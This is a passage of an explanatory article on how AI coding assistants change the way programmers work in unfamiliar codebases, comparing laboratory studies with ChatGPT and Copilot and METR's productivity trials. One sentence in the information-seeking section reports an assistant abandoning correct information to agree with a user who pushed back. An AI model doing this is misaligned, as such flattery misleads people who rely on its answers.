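# How AI assistants change the way programmers solve problems in unfamiliar code

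## Changing code that someone else wrote

Most software lasts far longer than it took to write, and most later work on it consists of repairs and additions, often made by people who did not write the original code. A new employee or a student joining a group project, for example, has to change an unfamiliar codebase (the project's collection of files) without breaking it. Software engineers call this a brownfield task, after the builders' term for a site that already has something standing on it. Since about 2021, programmers have been able to use AI assistants for parts of this work. These are programs built on large language models that propose, explain or edit code. Researchers have only recently begun to compare, step by step, how programmers work with and without these assistants.

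Anderson, Vaz Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT*, compared ten student developers in a laboratory, five with ChatGPT and five without. For the study, they built a web application with about 35,000 lines of code in 227 files, written in TypeScript, a variant of the JavaScript language that web pages use. In the study's scenario, the previous developer has left the account registration feature half finished, and a programmer who has never seen the code has to complete it.

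The application's front end runs in the visitor's browser and shows the registration form. The back end runs on a server, receives what the visitor typed and stores it in a database. To finish the feature, the programmer has to write three new functions (named blocks of code that each do one job) and change an existing function and the routes, which determine which function handles each request. These edits span five files and depend on three outside libraries and two existing definitions of what a user account contains. The feature is finished when the programmer can start the application, fill in the form and see a message confirming the new account.

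### Where the time goes

The hard part is knowing which five of the 227 files matter, and a programmer has to open many files to find them. *An Industrial Case Study of Program Artifacts Viewed During Maintenance Tasks* (Zou and Godfrey, 2006) found that within a given task, the files and other items that developers only viewed outnumbered the ones they changed.

The largest measurement of how programmers divide their working time predates AI assistants. *Measuring Program Comprehension* (2017), by Xia, Bao and colleagues, analysed two weeks of ordinary work by 78 developers on seven projects at two Chinese IT companies, 3,148 hours in all. Software on their computers recorded mouse and keyboard activity in code editors, web browsers and document readers. Typing code counted as editing. Searching, clicking links and browsing the list of files counted as navigation. Inspecting a program's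 output or moving the mouse over a page counted as comprehension, as did every pause of between one second and five minutes, on the assumption that the programmer was thinking. By this measure, comprehension took 57.6 percent of working time, navigation 24 percent and editing 5 percent.

The pause rule may be unreliable. Xia and colleagues checked their software against screen recordings that two of the developers labelled by hand, and the shares agreed to within a quarter of a percentage point. But a developer reviewing a still screen may not remember whether they spent a four-minute pause thinking about the code or taking a break.

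The figure may also be low for a newcomer, since these developers were mostly working on their own projects. Junior developers spent a larger share of their time on comprehension than senior ones, and five of the ten developers interviewed said that not knowing the business behind the software was an obstacle. One participant, new to his team, logged 96 hours in the two weeks while getting to know the project, but the researchers excluded him from the analysis.

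Other estimates vary with the method. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) cite 52 to 70 percent for the time that developers spend understanding existing code. The top of that range matches an earlier logging study of 18 developers, most of them students, which covered only activity inside the code editor. Xia and colleagues also cite 35 percent from a laboratory study, *An Exploratory Study of How Developers Seek, Relate, and Collect Relevant Information* (Ko, Myers and colleagues, 2006), but that figure is the time programmers lost to the mechanics of moving between pieces of code, such as scrolling and hunting for the right tab. The same programmers spent about a fifth of their time editing, four times the share in the Chinese companies, but they worked on a program of only 503 lines and had 70 minutes to finish five tasks.

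### How programmers read code they do not know

Programmers do all this reading to build a mental model, which *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution* (von Mayrhauser and Vans, 1995) defines as an internal, working representation of the software. For the registration feature, a good mental model includes the path an email address takes from the form to the server to the database, and the path the confirmation takes back. It also includes facts that are easy to miss when reading one file at a time. For instance, the front end and the back end run as separate programs on different ports (numbered network addresses), so a programmer has to know which of them is answering.

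A programmer who has built registration forms before expects a form, code that checks the input and code that stores it, and can start by looking for each. This is called top-down reading. The programmer forms a hypothesis and searches for beacons, which are cues that point to a familiar pattern, such as a function named Sort or a swap of two values inside a loop. In the researcher Ruven Brooks's account, summarised by von Mayrhauser and Vans, hypotheses drive the whole process and fail in three ways: the programmer cannot find code to confirm the hypothesis, one piece of code fits several hypotheses, or some of the code fits none.

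Without such experience a programmer has to read bottom-up, from individual statements towards their purpose. The classic account is *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations in Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs* (Pennington, 1986). When code is completely new, programmers first work out its control flow, meaning the order in which statements run and where the program loops or branches. They group statements into chunks and label each one. After that, they usually connect the code to the real world. In the registration example, this is when they see that inserting a row into a table gives the visitor an account.

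Programmers also choose how much of the code to read. *GazePrinter* (Kuang, Söderberg and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a systematic strategy, which yields a thorough understanding of how the components affect one another, with an as-needed strategy, in which the programmer reads only the code close to the goal. Early experiments used programs short enough to read from end to end, and programmers who did so made fewer errors. The registration application would fill 700 pages at fifty lines a page, which is too much to read just to finish a form, so the programmer reads as needed and accepts a partial mental model and the risk that the missing part matters.

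Von Mayrhauser and Vans observed that programmers mix these strategies. A programmer reading unfamiliar code line by line may recognise a beacon, form a hypothesis about what the code does, then return to reading line by line on reaching a passage that makes no sense. The classic models have little evidence from programs of realistic size. Pennington's programs ran to 200 lines, and in the 1995 survey only one experiment on the elements of code understanding had used a program of more than 40,000 lines. Levy and Feitelson, in *Understanding Large-Scale Software Systems*, argue from interviews with experienced developers, architects and managers that understanding a system is a different activity from understanding a piece of code. The older models probably explain how a programmer reads a function better than how the programmer finds it.

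### Following cues

To study how programmers find the right function, Ko and colleagues gave ten experienced Java users a small drawing program with no comments or documentation and asked them to fix three faults and add two features. They transcribed every action from video. Developers started a task 48 times, and 40 of those times they began by searching the code for a promising word. On average, 88 percent of a developer's searches led to nothing that was useful later, and developers spent about 25 of their 70 minutes inspecting irrelevant code.

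Misleading names caused much of the waste. When part of the drawing area failed to repaint, most developers searched for "paint" and found a function called paintComponent, which had nothing to do with the fault. Ko and colleagues explain this with information foraging theory, which compares people looking for information to animals following a scent to food. In code, the scent comes from names, comments and file titles, and a poor scent leads developers to the wrong place. The developers in the study searched until something looked relevant, related it to the code that it called or that called it, and collected whatever they expected to need. When they stopped finding relevant code, they searched again. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that well-placed comments might have led to fewer failed searches.

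Sherwood and Murphy (2008), in *Reducing Code Navigation Effort with Differential Code Coverage*, found that professional programmers often needed to trace which code had run, and often guessed wrong.

Some programmers are much better than others at changing unfamiliar code. In *How Effective Developers Investigate Source Code* (2004), Robillard, Coelho and Murphy asked five developers to add an option to turn off autosave in a 65,000-line text editor. Each had an hour to study the code without editing it and two hours to make the change. Two produced excellent solutions in about half the time allowed, two failed, and one produced a solution that worked but was poor.

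The successful pair wrote a plan naming the functions they meant to change and followed it. They moved through the code by searching for keywords and following references from one function to another, while the unsuccessful pair scrolled and browsed. The successful pair also looked at more functions at the start and returned to the same ones less often. The developers who did badly tended to put their whole change in one place, even where the editor's design called for spreading it out. One of them scrolled to the function the task depended on, paused with the word "Autosave" on the screen, and then moved on. Robillard and colleagues liken this to inattention blindness, the failure to see something in plain view because attention is elsewhere.

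A study of five people is too small to show why some succeed. The two who failed were also the least experienced, so their habits may have been more a result of inexperience than a cause of failure. But the two who succeeded were not the two most experienced, and planning evidently did not slow them down.

### Polya's four phases

George Polya's 1945 guide to solving mathematical problems, *How to Solve It*, divides the work into understanding the problem, devising a plan, carrying it out and looking back. Anderson and colleagues use the same division for programming, and it fits the registration feature fairly well.

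- **Understanding.** The programmer reads the team lead's instructions, starts the application, tries to register and meets an error message. Then comes the search for the code that handles accounts, and for what the existing definitions require of a user.
- **Planning.** The programmer breaks the job into parts, such as storing the user, receiving the request and connecting the form, and decides what to tackle first.
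- **Acting.** This covers writing the functions, often by copying the pattern of a similar one nearby, adding temporary lines that print what the program is doing, and running the parts that exist so far.
- **Looking back.** The programmer runs the finished feature, registers a test user, perhaps tries the same email address twice, and considers whether the approach was sound.

Programmers don't always follow the phases in the order listed. When a test fails at the end, the programmer returns to the understanding phase and sometimes discovers that the plan was based on a mistake. The boundaries between phases are also partly a matter of convention. Anderson and colleagues count running a partial solution as acting and running a complete one as looking back, so the measured share of time in each phase depends on such choices.

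### Handing part of the work to a tool

In a 2016 review, the psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert describe cognitive offloading as the use of physical action to reduce the mental demands of a task. Examples include writing down a phone number and tilting one's head to read a crooked sign.

Programmers often relied on external reminders before AI. The developers whom Ko and colleagues watched used open tabs, scroll positions and the file list to keep track of code they expected to need again. This was unreliable, because when they closed tabs to make room for another task, they later needed about a minute on average to recover their place. The written plans in Robillard's study served the same purpose more reliably.

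A programmer can also offload work to an AI assistant. An open tab stores the result of a search the programmer has already done, whereas an assistant can do the search, propose the plan or write the function. The programmer may then finish the change with a less complete mental model of the code than it would once have required. Qiao and colleagues point out that teachers have long treated a working solution as a sign that the student understood the code, and argue that generated code weakens this inference.

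How much work a programmer can offload depends on the kind of assistant. The kinds differ in whether the programmer or the assistant reads the project's files, types the change, and runs the code. The dates below are rough and mark when each kind came into common use.

| Assistant | Reads the files | Types the change | Runs the code | From about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | The programmer; the tool uses code near the cursor | The tool proposes the next lines; the programmer accepts, edits or ignores them | The programmer | 2021–2022 |
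| Chat assistant | The programmer, who chooses what to paste into the chat | The assistant drafts code; the programmer moves it into the project | The programmer | Late 2022 |
| Coding agent | The agent, which opens files itself | The agent | The agent, and the programmer if they wish | 2024–2025 |

GitHub Copilot, which appeared in 2021, popularized this kind of autocomplete. Editors could already finish a half-typed name, but Copilot could propose an entire function. In the registration example, it helps once the programmer has opened the right file and placed the cursor in the right spot, by which point most of the searching is over.

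Programmers can ask ChatGPT, released in November 2022, why an error message appears or what a storage function should look like. In its basic form, though, it relies on what they paste in for information about their program. If they leave out the definition of a user account, it may produce plausible code that doesn't match that definition.

Product names are a poor guide to these differences. Copilot began as autocomplete and later gained a chat window and an agent, so a result about "Copilot" means little without the study's date and the features participants could use.

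A programmer can ask a coding agent to finish the registration feature, and the agent will search the project, edit the files, start the application and read any errors. Programmers differ in how closely they supervise this, but they can now see the confirmation message appear without having opened any of the five files.

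## How assisted and unassisted programmers have been compared

Researchers can't measure an assistant's effect on work in unfamiliar code by having one programmer make the same change with and without it, because the programmer knows the code by the second attempt. Instead, they can compare different people on the same task (a between-subjects design) or the same people on two similar tasks (a within-subjects design). Differences between the people can distort the first comparison, and what people learn from one task can distort the second by preparing them for the other.

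Anderson and colleagues put different people in each condition for their registration task. Shihab, Hundhausen and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness*, had ten undergraduates add one feature to a web application without Copilot and a similar feature with it. Qiao and colleagues (2025) repeated that experiment with graduate students in *Comprehension-Performance Gap in GenAI-Assisted Brownfield Programming*, which they revised in 2026 as *Faster but Not Wiser*. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a much larger trial, but in familiar code, timing developers on projects they had worked on for years.

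| Study | Participants | Code | Assistant | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | 10 advanced students | 35,000 lines, unfamiliar | ChatGPT with GPT-4o, early 2025 | Different people | 3 of 5 finished with ChatGPT, 1 of 5 without |
| Shihab and colleagues | 10 undergraduates | 3,818 lines, unfamiliar | Copilot, June to November 2024 | Same people, unassisted first | First task took 34.9% less time; 6.3 tests passed against 4.2 |
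| Qiao and colleagues | 15 graduate students | Same as above | Copilot | Same people, unassisted first | First task took 50.7% less time; 7.2 tests passed against 4.2 |
| Becker and colleagues | 16 experienced developers | 1.1 million lines on average, familiar | Mostly Cursor with Claude, early 2025 | Same people, chance decides each task | Tasks took 19% longer with AI |

### Five students with ChatGPT and five without

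Anderson and colleagues recruited eleven people, one of whom withdrew partway through. Most were upper-year students at a Canadian university, and all had worked in industry as junior developers. Each attended a three-hour session between February and May 2025, so the results reflect ChatGPT as it was then, a year before the paper appeared.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group could use the web and a paid ChatGPT account, with GPT-4o as the default model. The other could use only the web, without the AI-written summaries that search engines place above their results. One participant in this group opened two of these summaries by mistake, but found them unhelpful and stayed in the study. The researchers switched off Copilot and similar tools for everyone. Participants thought aloud while a facilitator took notes out of sight. When they finished, or when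 20 minutes remained, they answered questions about the code and sketched how the parts of the system fitted together.

Three of the five ChatGPT users completed the registration feature, compared with one of the five unassisted participants. The unassisted participant who finished took 29 minutes, while the three ChatGPT users who finished took 48, 75 and 137 minutes. Average task times were 99 minutes without ChatGPT and 100 with it, but these averages include people who stopped at different points without finishing, one of them after 74 minutes.

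Fisher's exact test, which suits very small samples, shows how easily chance could produce a gap as large as the one between success rates of 60 percent and 20 percent. Suppose that ChatGPT made no difference, so the four people who finished would have finished in either group. Chance then determines only how many of those four landed in the ChatGPT group. The 210 ways to choose four finishers from the ten participants divide as follows.

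| Finishers in the ChatGPT group | Finishers in the unassisted group | Ways out of 210 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 3 | 50 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 2 | 100 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 1 | 50 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 0.02 |

The two-sided p-value is the total probability of the observed split and every split that is no more likely. That covers every row except the even one, so p is 110/210, or about 0.52. If the assistant had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear about half the time.

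Researchers usually look for a p-value below 0.05. With four finishers among ten people, a result in the assistant's favour could have reached that threshold only if all four were in the ChatGPT group, which gives 10/210, or 0.048. An experiment this small will also usually miss a large real effect. If ChatGPT truly raised the chance of finishing from 20 to 60 percent, a study with five people per group would reach p < 0.05 only about one time in seven. With 40 people, the same success rates, 12 of 20 against 4 of 20, would give a p-value of about 0.02.

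The result is therefore compatible with both no benefit from ChatGPT and a very large one. Anderson and colleagues call the study exploratory and write that ten participants are too few to attribute the higher success rate to AI.

A second reason for caution is that the groups differed in experience. The three people with the most industry experience (eight, five and four years) were all in the ChatGPT group, and they were the only ChatGPT users who finished. The two who failed had one year each. Nobody in the unassisted group had more than two years. Random assignment evens out such differences in a large study, but with ten people there is a one in six chance that the three most experienced end up in the same group. Experience alone could explain most of the results, though one unassisted participant with less than two years in industry finished in 29 minutes. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge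 that differences in expertise make it harder to attribute outcomes to the assistant.

A sample of ten is better for showing that something can happen than for showing how often it does. One participant getting stuck because of wrong advice from ChatGPT is enough to show that this happens. The researchers had up to three hours of screen recording and spoken reasoning for each person, so they could also see what led to it. A larger study that recorded only finishing times would have missed this.

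### The same students with and without Copilot

Shihab and colleagues wanted students who could program for the web but were not yet used to AI. They accepted third- and fourth-year undergraduates with an A or A- in a web development course, a substantial project outside the course, and little or no experience of AI programming assistants. Eight of the ten students had never used Copilot.

The application had 3,818 lines, far fewer than the one in the ChatGPT study, and ran in the browser with no server or database. Participants added a field for entering a distance, with a switch between miles and kilometres, and an option for users to choose a profile picture. Both features required the same three steps: adding elements to a form, making them respond to the user, and saving what the user entered. Each feature came with 13 automated tests that participants could run at any time.

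The two features need to be equally hard for a within-subjects comparison. The researchers first tried a search bar and a sorting function on 13 pilot participants, found them too different, and replaced both. Correct solutions to the final pair need 80 and 71 lines of code and almost the same number of statements. Half the participants started with the distance feature and half with the picture feature, so any remaining difference in difficulty would not favour either condition.

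Participants had up to 30 minutes for each feature. The researchers timed only the first step because it was the only one that everyone completed in both conditions. It took an average of 21.4 minutes without Copilot and 14.0 minutes with it. Within the time limit, participants passed an average of 4.2 of the 13 tests without Copilot and 6.3 with it.

Ten people were enough for statistical significance in this study because each person was compared with themselves. Shihab and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the ten people's changes by size, from 1 to 10, and adds up the ranks for each direction. The ranks total 55, so if there were no effect, each direction's sum should be about 27. For the time on the first step, the smaller sum was 7, which gives a p-value of 0.04. For tests passed, the p-value was 0.01.

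One participant guessed that Copilot had made them four or five times as productive, but on the step the researchers could time, the group as a whole worked about one and a half times as fast.

Qiao and colleagues used the same application, features and tests, but recruited their participants from an online graduate course in software engineering. The tasks were a required assignment, and students could choose whether to release their data. The researchers did not screen for experience with web development or AI. The first version of the paper had 18 participants, including three from a pilot study, and 13 used generative AI at least weekly. The revised version has 15. Students worked unsupervised and recorded their own screens and voices, while an add-on in the code editor kept time. The researchers excluded eight volunteers who had not followed the instructions or had misused the timer.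 They also added questions about the code after each feature, and scores did not improve with Copilot.

The gains were larger than in the first experiment. The graduate students may have benefited from knowing how to use AI tools or from a newer version of Copilot, or the difference may be due to chance. Copilot changed even during the undergraduate study, because Shihab and colleagues had not turned off automatic updates. In November 2024 one participant received a new feature that inserted code from the chat directly into the project, and used it for 40 percent of their code-writing time.

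Both experiments are flawed because every participant worked without Copilot first and with it second. By the time they used Copilot, participants had spent up to half an hour in the codebase and had learned how its forms were built, how it saved data and how to run the tests. The features had to be similar for a fair comparison, but this also made practice on the first more useful for the second.

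When everyone gets Copilot second, the difference between the conditions is *A* + *P*, where *A* is the effect of Copilot and *P* is the effect of practice, both measured in tests passed. This difference was 2.1 tests for the undergraduates and 3.0 for the graduate students, and the data can't separate the two effects. If half the participants had started with Copilot, practice would have helped their unassisted work instead, and the difference for them would have been *A* − *P*. Averaging the two halves would leave *A* alone. If practice was worth one test, Copilot's contribution for the undergraduates falls from 2.1 tests to 1.1.

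Shihab and colleagues chose this order to see how students worked before Copilot could influence them. Their concern is reasonable, because a student who has just watched Copilot build one form may copy its approach when building the next one alone. The algebra above holds only if practice carries over equally in both directions. But the researchers could have measured the problem by running some participants in the opposite order, and they acknowledge that they did not mitigate the learning effect.

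How much of the gain came from practice is a matter of judgement. Fatigue would have slowed the students on the Copilot task, which came late in a session of two hours or more. Qiao and colleagues point out that extra time in the codebase should also have raised scores on the questions about the code, and it did not. That may mean that practice had little effect, or that it helped and Copilot cancelled the benefit. Half an hour's familiarity with a small application seems unlikely to explain why the graduate students took half as long on the first step. Copilot probably sped up these students, but by less than the published percentages.

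All three laboratory experiments also pointed every participant to relevant files. The instructions in both Copilot studies named the files to edit, and the instructions for the registration feature included links to relevant files. These comparisons therefore mostly leave out the time programmers normally lose looking in the wrong places, and an assistant might save more or less of that time than of the time spent on the rest of the task.

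### Turning a recording into numbers

To find out how assisted programmers spend their time, researchers have to watch the recordings and label what each person is doing. They call this labeling "coding", which here doesn't mean programming, and they call the labels "codes".

Shihab and colleagues wrote their labels after watching sample sessions. The eleven main labels include viewing code, writing code, viewing web pages, writing a prompt, viewing Copilot's response and running tests. Some have sublabels. Writing code, for example, has separate sublabels for typing by hand, accepting an autocomplete suggestion and pasting code from the chat. Each label has a rule for when the activity starts and stops. Writing code starts when the participant begins typing in the editor and ends when they turn to something else, such as reading or testing.

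The result is a continuous record of each session, from which the researchers can calculate the share of time spent on each activity and how often one activity follows another. For instance, after writing a prompt, participants went straight to reading the response 78 percent of the time. A verification loop appears as repeated moves between writing code and viewing it.

Two people watching the same video may label it differently, so researchers check how well they agree. Three analysts in the undergraduate study separately labelled the same 90 minutes of video, 15 percent of the total, and compared their labels second by second. The measure they used, Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for the agreement that would arise by luck:

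alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when analysts agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Suppose two analysts label 100 seconds of video, split evenly between viewing code and writing code, and disagree on 10 of them. Labelling at random in the same proportions, they would disagree on about 50, so alpha is 1 − 10/50, or 0.8. Shihab and colleagues reached 0.91 on the main labels and 0.85 on the finer ones, then divided the remaining video among the three analysts. Qiao and colleagues reached 0.828 using the same labels on a 20 percent sample.

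These high values show only that the analysts applied the rules in the same way. The rules rely partly on cursor position, and a participant whose cursor is in the editor may be thinking or reading the instructions in another window. Shihab and colleagues note that eye tracking would have been more reliable. Measuring agreement by the second also gives most weight to long activities. Agreement about a five-minute stretch of reading adds 300 matching seconds, which can hide disagreement about short events such as a glance at a test result.

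Anderson and colleagues had a harder labelling problem because they wanted to know what participants were thinking. Their 25 codes include hypothesising, making an assumption and having an "aha" moment, which analysts had to infer partly from what participants said aloud. One researcher drafted the codes from the first sessions and grouped them under Polya's four phases. Two researchers then independently labelled the same two participants, discussed their differences and settled on final definitions. Each then labelled four of the remaining eight participants.

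The researchers do not give an agreement coefficient, and they mention small differences over when a behaviour began and ended, so they ask readers to treat their timings as patterns across participants, not precise durations. Some disagreement between analysts need not undermine a claim that both groups spent most of their time on understanding, but it would make a difference of two or three percentage points between the groups unreliable.

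### Experienced developers in code they know

Becker and colleagues at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their project for five years on average. Each one listed real tasks the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, the researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI.

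This design avoids the main weaknesses of the laboratory studies. Every developer worked in both conditions, so differences in skill between people matter much less than in the ChatGPT study. Developers chose the order of their tasks, but neither condition always came first. The study also had far more observations, with 246 tasks averaging two hours each. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat assistant and coding agent, running Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They could also choose not to use AI.

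Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent longer. The estimate comes from a regression:

log(*T*) = α + β × AI + δ × log(*F*)

Here *T* is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not, and *F* is the developer's forecast of how long the task would take without AI. Because the equation uses logarithms, a β of about 0.17 means that tasks take about 19 percent longer when AI is allowed. Including the forecast adjusts for differences in task difficulty. By chance, the tasks in the AI condition were slightly longer to begin with, and simply comparing average times would have given a slowdown of 34 percent.

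The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Experts in machine learning and economics forecast reductions of 38 and 39 percent, respectively. Programmers' impressions of how much time an assistant saved them are evidently much less reliable than measured times.

To see where the time went, METR had people label 128 screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. The researchers discarded recordings with broken video, forbidden AI use or times that did not match what the developer had reported, leaving 74 that covered 84 hours. In the 44 where AI was allowed, developers spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4 percent waiting for it. They spent a smaller share of their time writing code, reading and searching for information than developers without AI, and a somewhat larger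 share idle. They used no AI in about a sixth of the 44 recordings. The labelling began with the shorter recordings, so the shares may not hold for longer tasks.

Recording may change how people work. One participant writes on domenic.me that he completed 19 tasks over about a month of weekends, with more than 31 hours of recordings. He says he was less easily distracted than usual because someone was always watching. If other participants reacted the same way, they drifted between browser tabs less than they do in ordinary work, both with and without AI.

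Becker and colleagues think the developers' knowledge of the code partly explains the slowdown. Someone who already knows which function to change gains little from an assistant's offer to find it, and still has to check the result. In the trial, the slowdown was larger on the kinds of task developers had done many times before and on tasks they could complete from memory. Developers found AI more useful outside their expertise. One developer, who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves a version of the code) for the first time, thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI.

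This fits with the gains in the Copilot experiments, and Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large speedups in unfamiliar code. But familiarity is only one of the differences between the studies. Their developers worked on projects almost 300 times the size of the Copilot application, many with strict rules about style, testing and documentation, and another contributor usually had to approve the work. The students only had to pass a set of tests, and they had spent far less time programming than the developers. None of these studies tested the same developers on familiar and unfamiliar code under the same conditions, which would have made the two sets of results easier to reconcile.

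### Developers who will not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more people. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones contributed more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers 18 percent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and the new recruits 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include no effect.

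METR considers these numbers an unreliable guide to AI's effect on developers by then. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two.

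A trial can underestimate how much time an assistant saves if developers leave out tasks they don't want to do by hand. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and an assistant would save 80 percent of the time on four of them and nothing on the other six. The true saving is 32 percent. If the developer submits only the six, because doing any of the other four by hand would be miserable, the trial will measure a saving of zero. Random assignment still makes the comparison fair, but only for the submitted tasks.

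METR had cut the pay from 150 to 50 dollars an hour, which probably made the problem worse because developers lost less money by refusing. Some developers were also less likely to finish a task once they learned they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran a coding agent on one task while working on something else, which made it hard to tell how long either had taken. METR believes the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, but describes its data as very weak evidence of how much larger.

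In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside analyst writing as TFD (2026) reanalyzed the published data and found a speedup of 6 percent across all tasks. The speedup was 12 percent on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5 percent on the rest. The developer who gained most was about 25 percent faster. TFD also estimated an overall speedup of about 20 percent by assuming that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the high end of the data. TFD describes this as a deliberately generous guess, and the speedup on tasks that nobody submitted can't be calculated from the data. Still, the estimate suggests that the modest gains measured in the trial are compatible with considerably larger ones outside it.

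METR lists several ways to repair the design, including shorter and better-paid experiments and a return to tasks set by the researchers. Set tasks would stop developers from holding back the work that suits AI best, but people could still decline to take part. It is also no longer clear what an unassisted programmer represents. Some students in Anderson and colleagues' web-only group said that they could not do the task without AI. Taking ChatGPT away from someone who programs with it every day measures the effect of losing a habit as well as the benefit of the tool. Shihab and colleagues largely avoided this problem in 2024 by choosing students who had hardly used AI assistants, but such students are likely to become harder to find.

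## Understanding the code: reading, searching and asking

In Anderson and colleagues' study, the student developers who worked on the registration feature spent about two thirds of their time in Polya's understanding phase, whether or not they had ChatGPT (an average of 67 percent without it and 69 percent with it). Sessions averaged about 100 minutes, so participants typically spent more than an hour working out how the system behaved and what the task required.

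The groups of five were too small to rule out an effect of ChatGPT on the share of time spent on understanding. Individuals varied a lot, with standard deviations of 13 percentage points in the unassisted group and 10 in the ChatGPT group. A 95 percent confidence interval calculated from these figures runs from a share about 15 points lower with ChatGPT to one about 19 points higher. The share also doesn't measure speed, because a programmer who did everything twice as fast would still spend the same proportion of the time on understanding.

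The analysts also counted getting explanations from ChatGPT as understanding, so this phase could take just as long even if participants spent it differently. Much of what they did was the same in both groups. All ten participants asked themselves questions, interpreted the instructions and read code bottom-up, and nine formed hypotheses. Four people in each group read logs or error messages to find out what was going on. The clearest difference was where they looked for help. All five participants without ChatGPT used the web to understand something. Of the five who had ChatGPT, two used the web for this and four used ChatGPT.

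### From web pages to answers

Shihab and colleagues timed this shift in the Copilot experiment. The table shows the activities closest to understanding, as shares of the students' time.

| Activity | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing code | 26.6% | 22.0% |
| Viewing web pages | 13.5% | 1.9% |
| Viewing Copilot's responses | – | 12.5% |
| Writing prompts | – | 14.3% |
| Viewing the running application | 10.8% | 10.0% |
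| Viewing the task instructions | 10.6% | 9.0% |

In a full 30-minute session, web viewing drops from about four minutes to about half a minute with Copilot, and no student spent a larger share of time on the web. Web pages and Copilot's responses together took 14.4 percent of the time, close to what web pages alone had taken without Copilot. The students seem to have replaced reading web pages with reading Copilot's responses, although some of the new reading was not explanation, since the label for viewing responses also covers autocomplete suggestions. Writing prompts took additional time, mostly from writing code.

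The smaller drop in code viewing may not be real. The p-value was 0.36, and some students looked at the code more with Copilot than without it. Even if the drop is real, practice could explain it, because students always did the Copilot task second. The instructions also named the relevant files, so there was little searching for Copilot to replace.

In interviews, students welcomed the change. One described unassisted work as "a lot of jumping back and forth" between writing code and searching, and said that with Copilot they no longer had to go to Google. Another said that the hard part of a web search was working out which source to use.

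Logs of professional developers suggest the opposite. JetBrains Research, in *Understanding AI's Impact on Developer Workflows* (2026), compared 400 developers who used AI with 400 who did not, from October 2022 to October 2024. The paper on these logs, *Evolving with AI* (2026), reports a rising trend in context switching among the AI users. The users surveyed had noticed little change apart from getting more done. An assistant may well reduce trips to the browser during a half-hour task even if developers switch more over a whole working day, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure. The students' accounts are weak evidence on this point, since the professionals didn't notice the change in their own behaviour.

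### How asking differs from searching

Suppose a programmer working on the registration feature needs to store the new account in the database. The programmer searches by typing a few words into the editor's search box or a search engine, guesses from file names or page titles which result to open, reads the passage around the match, and goes back to the results if the guess was wrong. Most guesses are wrong, as Ko and colleagues saw, but some of the reading is useful anyway. Someone looking for the code that stores users may come across the code that stores orders, notice how it handles errors, and learn which file connects to the database.

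To ask a chat assistant, the programmer writes a question, chooses which code to paste in with it, and receives one answer written for that question. Unlike a search, this gives the programmer no list of results to choose from and no neighbouring code to read along the way. The programmer still has to judge what is relevant, but does so when choosing what to paste, before seeing any results. The answer then determines which parts of the code and which general facts come up.

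Assistants can save a lot of time, given how long the developers in Ko's study spent on irrelevant code. The downside of skipping that code is harder to measure. The successful developers in Robillard's study read more widely at the start, which suggests that some of this reading is useful, but none of them had an assistant.

Al Haque, LaToza and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development*, surveyed 128 software practitioners, most with five years of experience or less, and interviewed 17. Interviewees liked getting answers from AI without sifting through documentation, and some used AI to find the right keywords for a web search. But one said that an answer covers only "the range of questions I have in my mind". Another asked about ArgParse, a Python library for reading command-line options, and learned from the official documentation that the AI's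 answer had left out earlier steps.

Newcomers to a codebase are especially exposed to this problem because it is hard for them to ask about parts of the system they have not yet seen. P10, a ChatGPT user in Anderson and colleagues' study, asked for help with a change to a TypeScript project but did not paste in all of its interfaces, which define the data an object contains. ChatGPT proposed modifying one of the interfaces in the prompt, when the right solution was to use a different one that already existed. P10 held off on that change, read more of the code, and pasted in all the interfaces. ChatGPT then eventually proposed the correct solution.

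ChatGPT had only the pasted code, so its first answer could not have alerted P10 to the missing definition. Searching the whole project for the word "interface" would have listed every definition, including those P10 had not thought to look for. P10 avoided changing the wrong interface by reading the code, but a less patient programmer would have changed it.

Searching and asking also differ in who checks the information. Readers of a public forum such as Stack Overflow can vote on an answer, correct it or argue about it, but only the person who asked sees a chat assistant's answer. Al Haque and colleagues conclude that this moves the burden of checking from the community to the individual. One interviewee had seen an assistant give correct information and then change it to agree with the interviewee, so pushing back on an answer is not a reliable way to test it. Interviewees often preferred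 to ask a colleague about the coding patterns of a large codebase.

These are self-reported habits from a time when nearly all respondents used ChatGPT and only about half used GitHub Copilot. Assistants that open the project's files themselves have since made much of the pasting unnecessary, but the programmer still has to decide what to ask.

### Starting from the running application

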